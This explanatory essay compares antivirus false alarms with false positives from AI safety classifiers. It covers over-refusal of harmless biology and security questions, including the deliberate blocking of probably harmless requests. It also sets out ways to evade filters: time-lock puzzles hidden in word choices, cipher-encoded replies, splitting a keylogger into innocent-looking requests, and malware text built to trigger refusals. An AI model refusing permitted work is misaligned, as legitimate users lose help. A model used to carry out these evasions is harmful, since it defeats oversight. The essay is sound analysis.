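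A flag that is right 2 percent of the time is still informative, because it raises the probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50. That may be enough to withhold one answer or run a check that takes more compute. But it would be a bad reason to ban a customer, since 98 percent of the flagged exchanges are innocent.

### Choosing a threshold

To compare two settings of the threshold, let N be the number of exchanges, L the cost of a miss and c the cost of a false alarm:

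expected cost = N × [b × m × L + (1 − b) × f × c]

Suppose a lenient setting misses two of the ten harmful exchanges and raises 500 false alarms, while a strict setting misses one and raises 3,800. If each false alarm costs $1, the totals are:

| Cost of one miss | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,500 | $4,800 |
| $3,300 | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| $100,000 | $200,500 | $103,800 |

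The strict setting prevents one miss but causes 3,300 more false alarms, so it is cheaper only if a miss costs more than 3,300 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss cost more than about $1 million, blocking everything would be cheapest.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single exchange. If the probability of harm is p, blocking is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

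p > c / (c + L)

If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the operator should block any exchange with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. Most of the exchanges it blocks may then be harmless, even though the threshold is right.

Nobody knows L for something as rare and severe as a biological attack. The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. A company will block too much if it ignores its users' lost time and too little if it ignores harm to outsiders.

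### False alarms in antivirus software

Antivirus testers penalize companies whose products raise false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the clean programs that 20 consumer products flagged in March 2026. Kaspersky flagged two and Panda flagged 54. AV-Comparatives lowers the score of any product that flags more than ten, and nine of the 20 did. Without such a penalty, a company could easily raise its detection score by loosening its rules for flagging programs.

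The counts can change a lot in six months. The September 2025 figures here come from AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025):

| Product | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 |
| K7 | 8 | 24 |
| ESET | 10 | 16 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 3 |
| McAfee | 46 | 14 |
| Panda | 85 | 54 |

Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms in both rounds and Panda the most, but Microsoft went from among the worse products to second best. Part of that change may come from the clean files, which were probably not all the same in the two rounds.

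Antivirus errors also fall most heavily on people who write or use uncommon software, because companies usually approve very popular programs in advance or correct false alarms about them quickly. In March 2026, 15 of the 20 products wrongly flagged the same program, Thinkgrinder. These mistakes were not independent, because several of the products share a detection engine. AV-Comparatives complains that some companies defend a false alarm by pointing out that other companies' products flag the same file.

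Occasionally a false alarm involves a file that almost everyone has. On April 21, 2010, McAfee released an update that caused its scanner to wrongly flag svchost.exe as a virus. Windows needs this file to run many of its basic services. The scanner quarantined it on computers with a common version of Windows XP. Many then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so technicians often had to repair them one at a time. News reports described hospitals in Rhode Island postponing elective surgery.

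That would be a single entry in a count of false alarms. Tests rarely include such cases, because companies notice and fix them within hours. But AV-Comparatives warns that a rule that wrongly flags a rare file today can flag an important one later. Even one customer's report can create a lot of engineering and support work. Both AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* say that false alarms can disrupt people's work as much as real malware does.

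A false refusal from a chatbot does less harm than an antivirus false alarm that disables the user's computer. The harms are closer when a model is working on a long task by itself, because a refusal partway through can waste all the work it has done so far.

### Refusals and computing costs

The figures of 0.38 and 0.05 percent in the first example are the published refusal rates for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers and for the final system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic in December 2025. They also give figures for the systems in between:

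| System | Share of production traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The previous generation in this table is a later version of the 2025 design. Most of the apparent fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent therefore came before the exchange classifier and the probe. The final system refused slightly more often than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage over them is that it uses less computing power.

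The 0.38 percent figure is also uncertain. Anthropic reported this increase in refusals after adding the classifiers, based on a test of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 additional refusals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. If the previous generation in the table had about the same overhead, the final system would add about 0.8 percent (3.5 percent of 23.7 percent). The real figure could differ because the systems protected different models.

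All these refusal rates are flag rates, which include correct refusals as well as mistakes. If a system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, its false alarms are at most 0.05 percent of traffic. When harmful requests are very rare, the flag rate is probably close to the false positive rate.

Rates also depend on the unit. If every exchange had an independent 0.05 percent chance of a flag, a session with 100 exchanges would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Fable's safeguards are broader than the earlier ones, but comparing that figure with 0.05 percent doesn't show by how much.

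### Which users get blocked?

The average false positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose life scientists account for 10,000 of the million exchanges and receive 400 of the 500 false flags. Their false positive rate is 4 percent and everyone else's is about 0.01 percent, but the average is still 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their own system, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

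Word lists and concept filters both burden particular groups of users. A ban on "shoot" repeatedly affects photographers, but they can write "portrait session" instead. A virologist whose honest question triggers a concept filter can't get around it by rewording, because the filter is designed to ignore wording. Someone who tries several versions may even look like an attacker searching for a jailbreak.

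There is some direct evidence for the second part. In seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
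| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered all 120 questions. One of the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked was about natural selection in giraffes.

The blocks clearly cluster, with 43 in the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine and none in the other four. The rates for individual subjects are much less certain. None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked, but the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent. School biology was blocked more often than virology, which the tester emphasizes, but a gap this large would occur about 10 percent of the time if the two subjects had the same true rate.

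These blocks may also not have been classifier errors. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The giraffe question was harmless, so blocking it was a false alarm from a student's point of view, but a more accurate classifier trained to follow the same policy would have blocked it too.

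The evidence for computer security is mixed. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports complaints from security researchers that Fable 5 blocked simple tasks such as analyzing code. These complaints could be consistent with the 15 unblocked exam questions if the classifier responds more to practical work than to textbook knowledge. But they don't show how often false alarms happen, because people rarely report the requests that went through.

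Professional testers found the same clustering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the safeguards diverted about 8 percent of its test tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

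Concepts other than science can also produce clusters of false alarms. On two models, for example, JBShield usually detected a toxic concept in harmless role-play, so people who write fiction with those models could often trigger this false detection.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and it means that a small jailbreak may reach only the requests in the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch.

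Anthropic justified the broad biology block by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. This resembles the case in the formula where a miss is so harmful that blocking everything does the least harm overall, although Anthropic applied the block mainly to one field. The company said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists therefore lost access to the model's full abilities in their field so that other users could have it sooner.

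Anthropic also tried to make each false alarm less disruptive. In its own apps, a weaker model normally answers blocked requests. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but only 56 percent when every block counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the scores were almost the same, at 75.1 and 74.9 percent. A user who asked about many subjects would hardly notice the blocks, but a scientist without the fallback would lose more than a third of the correct answers.

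The fallback doesn't always work smoothly. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves. In the 120-question test, run in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, blocks appeared as error messages. According to seconds0.pages.dev, one such error can stop a larger job that uses several AI agents. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users' harmless sessions stopped mid-task.

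Fixing a jailbreak can also create more false alarms for users. After Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet the company had found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so by its own account the jailbreak gave attackers no new ability.

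Since then, Anthropic has announced several large reductions. The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November ones from Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
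| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these reductions multiply, about 9 percent of the original biology blocks (0.15 × 0.6) and 16 percent of the original cybersecurity blocks (0.4 × 0.4) remain. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways and on different products.

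Some of the improvement comes from changing the rules instead of recognizing concepts better. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In September, the company began letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. Some requests that had been forbidden were now allowed, so blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

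The fourth prediction from the antivirus record was that looser matching would cause more false alarms. The June fix and the deliberately wide margins support it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's despite the fall in blocks. This is possible if the classifier has improved, just as some antivirus products have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than others. Confirming Anthropic's claim would require measuring how often the same attackers evade each version.

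More capable models may instead push developers toward broader safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity work. Its safeguards triggered less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more often than Opus 5's.

### Vetted users and users who leave

Another way to reduce false alarms is to vet users. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions in their field. If vetting works, harmful requests are rarer among these users, and the company can safely block less. Antivirus companies do something similar when they approve known programs in advance.

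Vetting spares approved users some false alarms but requires paperwork, and it doesn't help anyone who isn't approved. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, though it planned to add others. A student or independent researcher may have an equally legitimate question but no institution to vouch for them.

Users who can't get access may turn to another company's model. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples before DNA analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused for biosecurity reasons. The older Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored their answers between 60 and 85 percent. DeepSeek's cheapest answer cost four cents, and the refusal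 cost two.

This was a single question, which the authors chose after becoming frustrated with Claude's refusals. It shows that a false alarm can send a researcher to a competitor, but not how often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes similar feedback from Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Lost customers give Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce false alarms, but a small profession may bring in too little money for its complaints to matter much.

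### Malware that tries to cause a refusal

Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code, and these models have their own safeguards. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) described spyware that contained text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text did not affect how the spyware ran. It was apparently meant to make an AI tool refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

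ESET reported a similar case in an attack on a target in Ukraine, which it attributed to the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099. The malware included a decoy request about nuclear weapons. ESET describes what the attackers intended but doesn't report that any scanner refused.

If a malware scanner treats a language model's refusal as a clean result, a false alarm by the model's safeguard causes the scanner to miss malware. The safeguard's false positive rate on ordinary traffic is then of little use for predicting these misses, because the attacker chooses input to trigger the safeguard.

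Signatures and behavioral detection still work on files that a language model refuses to read, since neither relies on the model. ESET recommends that no single language model decide whether code is safe, and that a missing answer lead to further checks. Those checks take time and may require a human analyst, so an attacker who causes many refusals can create extra work for the defender even if no malware gets through.

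## Which limits of antivirus carry over to generative models?

No detector can identify every virus without error, and researchers have proved similar results about filters for language models. These proofs don't determine how many attacks a real filter will miss, which depends more on practical conditions, such as what attackers can study and who controls the model. AI developers are better off than antivirus companies in some of these respects and worse off in others.

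### A program that does the opposite

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counted any program as a virus if it can put a copy of itself, exact or altered, into other programs. He then proved that no detector can always tell whether a program is a virus. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Let D be a detector that can examine any program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer.

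2. An attacker writes a program C that contains a copy of D and runs it on C's own code.

3. If D's verdict is "virus", C does nothing more. It never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and the verdict was wrong.

4. If D's verdict is "not a virus", C infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and the verdict was wrong again.

Both verdicts are wrong, so D cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to signatures, heuristics and learned classifiers.

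Cohen used the same trick to show that no method can always recognize variants of a virus. Suppose two versions of a virus each run a detector that compares them, then behave in a way that makes its answer wrong. If the detector labels them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it labels them different, they do the same thing.

Fred Cohen thought that watching a program's behavior would not solve the problem of detecting viruses. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus because it writes an altered copy of itself into another program, so a monitor would have to distinguish this legitimate use from an infection. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, is more optimistic about monitors that block harmful actions as they happen. Such a monitor only has to assess what the program is doing now, and Evans sees no theoretical reason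 why it couldn't be perfect. He thinks the difficulty is defining harmful behavior precisely enough to block it without also blocking useful programs.

### Proofs about filters for language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this kind of reasoning to language models. Chatbots can write programs, and a result called Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to any nontrivial question about what a program does. No filter can therefore always tell whether a program in a prompt or an answer would behave acceptably. This assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues added a proof for answers of limited length. It has four assumptions:

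- The filter reads only the model's answer.

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.

- If a text is forbidden, so is every coded version that the user can decode.

- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose the filter permits "The soup needs salt" and forbids a recipe for a poison. A code can swap these two texts, so a user who knows the code can read the sentence about soup as the recipe. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid that sentence too. The same argument applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

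The third assumption is very demanding, because it forbids even a harmless remark about soup if somebody might have a codebook that translates it into forbidden information. A user who wrote that codebook would already have the information. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a general code, such as a cipher, and that the models of 2023 could not always apply one accurately. Newer models seem able to, since they lose little accuracy on disguised questions. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

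*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about filters that check prompts. The result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one type, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two prime numbers known only to the puzzle's maker.

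For example, start with 2, let n be 55, and square ten times. The results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. The maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut:

(5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40

2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40

2²⁴ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55

If the puzzle required a billion squarings instead of ten, the shortcut would be hardly any longer, because the exponent in the last line would still be less than 40. Real puzzles use enormous primes, so that nobody else can find them. An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

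1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.

2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent prompt. A choice between "big" and "large", for instance, can stand for a 0 or a 1.

3. The filter has too little computing time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the word choices look random.

4. The model recovers the hidden digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

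A filter that can't distinguish these attack prompts from innocent ones will flag both at the same rate. If it flags 1 percent of innocent prompts, it will miss about 99 percent of the attacks.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the digits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't read the model's internals. It also requires a model built to carry out the fourth step. If that model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing time fails. Another of the paper's theorems, about filters that check answers, shows that a model can be built so that no efficient filter can tell its harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

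Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived but warn against dismissing it for that reason. They cite Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, where attackers stole more than $60 million in 2016 by exploiting a type of flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason to take contrived attacks seriously, though we can't tell from one example how often they become real.

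### Why the proofs don't set an evasion rate

Cohen's theorem guarantees only that every detector is wrong about some program. It holds whether a scanner is wrong about one program in a trillion or half of them. Evans makes this point and adds that real computers have limited memory, so in theory a detector could run a program until it stopped or began to repeat itself. But even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this exception is as remote from practice as the theorem itself.

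Cohen also saw that useful detectors would have to make errors. He pointed out that although any particular virus can be caught by some detector, no detector catches every virus. How often viruses evade a detector in practice depends on which viruses people write and how much work it takes to find one the detector misses.

The 99 percent figure from Ball and colleagues' proof likewise applies to one special model. An ordinary chatbot would ignore the pattern of "big" and "large" and answer the innocent prompt, so the attack would fail. Both proofs about language models also apply to both weak and strong filters, so they can't explain why one filter misses far more than another.

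The proofs are more useful for identifying which defenses remain possible. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Glukhov and colleagues deliberately left out methods that use internal representations, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee such methods are reliable. Activation probes therefore fall outside the main assumptions of both papers, which is a reason to test them but not evidence that they work.

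### Who can study the defense?

Cohen's contradictory program has a practical equivalent. A malware author can buy a scanner and alter a file offline until it passes.

An attacker trying to get past a hosted model's safeguards has to send every attempt to the company that runs it. In Anthropic's bounty program, participants found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system. If each failed attempt raised a flag and Anthropic banned an account after ten flags, an attacker who needed 198,000 attempts would go through about 19,800 accounts. The company could also change its thresholds without telling anyone. Cohen suggested something similar for virus detectors, because an attacker who knows a fixed threshold can keep a virus just below it.

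Williams-King and colleagues report a related argument from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning. He suggested that research on protecting image classifiers may have made the problem too hard by giving attackers full access to the model. If so, defenses that fail under full access may still be useful when the model runs on a company's own servers. But Carlini also thought securing language models might be even harder.

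Attackers have succeeded without a copy of the defense, which is the strongest evidence that antivirus's problem carries over to generative models. The automated search described by Zhu and colleagues worked only by sending queries to Anthropic's classifiers, and it produced a jailbreak that got through at least 92 percent of the time.

Bans can also remove harmless users. If false positives were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05 percent, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would get 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a billion. A biologist with a false positive rate of 4 percent would average 40 flags over as many exchanges. A rule that banned accounts after ten flags would therefore ban nearly every biologist who used the model that much, but almost no ordinary users.

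### What the model has to understand

A processor can run a disguised virus without representing its purpose, but a language model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer usefully. Its activations may therefore contain a meaning that the text hides. In one of Glukhov and colleagues' examples, the user sends "all animals are equal" with every letter moved three places along the alphabet. The model's reply, also in code, decodes to most of the phrase that follows in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. A filter that reads only the reply gets nonsense, but the model had to recognize the quotation to continue it.

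A probe that reads the model's activations might help even against the attack with hidden puzzles. The model has to decrypt the harmful request before it can obey, and at that point its activations contain information that isn't available to any prompt filter. However, someone who built a model for this attack could also try to make those activations hard to read.

The antivirus technique closest to probing a model is emulation, which runs a virus in a simulation so that it decrypts itself and exposes its body. But the emulated run is separate from the real one, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects the simulation. A probe reads the same computation that produces the user's answer, so a prompt cannot cause one computation for the probe and a different one for the user. This is probably the best reason to expect concept-level defenses to do better than antivirus did.

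It is still possible to mislead a probe. An attacker can search for wordings that change the activations it reads, and some detectors caught few or none of the attacks aimed at them. The harmful meaning may also never be present in the model. Glukhov and colleagues show this with a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The user makes three requests in separate conversations:

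- an email from a company that asks the recipient to download an attachment

- a function that records keystrokes in a file

- a function that emails a file to a remote server

A user can split a plan into requests that each have legitimate uses, then combine the answers. No probe can detect a plan that exists only in the user's mind. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, so this method helps experts more than beginners.

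Malware authors can also divide the work among several programs, but those programs all have to run on the victim's computer, where one behavior monitor can watch them together. A chatbot user can spread the requests across several accounts, or across companies that don't share logs.

### Harm that depends on the reader

An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer to see whether it encrypts other files, but nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen by following them. Ball and colleagues give a less extreme example, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. The text may look ordinary, and the harm occurs only when the company carries out the plan.

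Harm also depends on who is asking. An explanation of how ransomware selects files to encrypt could help a student, a hospital's security team or an extortionist. All three could ask for it in the same words, with the same meaning, so a model's activations might be identical. Even a probe that detected the concept of ransomware perfectly would not distinguish the extortionist's request from the other two.

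Antivirus companies face a milder version of this problem, because observing what a program does is not always enough to decide whether it is malicious. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wants, or part of a bargain that the owner has knowingly accepted. Cohen described a program that asks for permission and then compresses other programs to save disk space, which meets his definition of a virus but which many users might welcome.

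The difference is one of degree, but it affects how accurately anyone can measure a filter. Suppose two experts label 1,000 requests and disagree about 30 of them. A filter that matched the first expert perfectly would still be wrong 3 percent of the time according to the second. To reduce that figure, the developer would need a clearer policy or more information about the user, rather than better representations.

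### Approving files, texts and people

An allowlist permits the items on it and forbids everything else. Antivirus companies can use partial allowlists because software comes in fixed files that many people share. With code signing, a software company attaches a cryptographic signature to each program it releases, so anyone can check who signed the program and whether it has changed since. A scanner can treat programs signed by a trusted company as probably safe, even ones it has never scanned.

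This means trusting the company and its tools instead. Cohen describes a rigged compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. It also recognized new versions of itself and rigged them too. An inspector could read the login program's source code, find nothing wrong, and approve a compiled program that contained the backdoor.

Free text is much harder to approve in advance, because people constantly write new sentences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Glukhov and colleagues note that a system that accepts only approved prompts and gives only approved answers would reduce the model to a large lookup table.

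Approving only the model's answers would not be enough. Suppose the model may answer only "yes" or "no". A user could ask it to write a forbidden text privately, convert it to zeros and ones, and answer "yes" if the first digit is 1. The user could reconstruct the whole text by asking about each digit. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. This would work only if the model were very capable and the company didn't check the prompts or notice the pattern.

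The nearest substitute for a list of approved texts is a list of approved people. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing access controls from computer security, so that a system trusts some users and sources more than others. Anthropic has done something similar with its Mythos models. The company at first considered all existing safeguards insufficient and gave only a handful of organizations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

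Less than three months later, in June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, Anthropic had expanded the verification programs through which life-science and cybersecurity organizations apply for Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

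Vetting provides information about purpose that may be missing from both the text and the activations. But approving a user is riskier than approving a sealed file, because the file's code stays the same while the user can send any request. A dishonest employee of an approved organization, or a thief with a stolen password, would face fewer safeguards than a member of the public. Vetting therefore works best if the company continues to log what approved users do.

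### When the attacker owns the model

Antivirus software normally protects the person who runs it, who therefore wants it to work. Safeguards on a generative model often protect other people from its user. This difference matters little while the company runs the model on its own servers, but it matters a great deal once the company releases the weights, because an attacker can then run the model without the filter.

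Like antivirus software, a concept-level defense that runs alongside a model works only while it is running, however accurate it is. A probe that can catch nearly all harmful requests on the developer's servers will catch none on a computer where someone has deleted it. Safeguards may also do little even when nobody has removed them. Forkast reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in a test.

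Open models also limit how long restrictions on hosted models can be effective. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, an attacker who can't access a restricted model may need to wait only a few months for an open one of similar ability. AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

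In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit what its next open model could do in the first place. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. Moonshot then tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. It compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open models on the same test:

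| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without them the new model would have been 57.2 percentage points ahead of its predecessor, so they removed only about a sixth of that gain. A model that is good at programming can apparently do much of what hacking requires without specific training in hacking.

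Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." By that standard the cuts made a difference, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the version without the cuts would have scored above it. Anyone seeking the best hacking help from an open model could still use DeepSeek's.

Removing training data has an advantage over a filter because there is no separate program to delete. But people who download the weights can train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website.

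The cuts also affect people with good intentions. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to repair it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it. A company that hosts its model can relax a filter for an approved security team, but everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened model.
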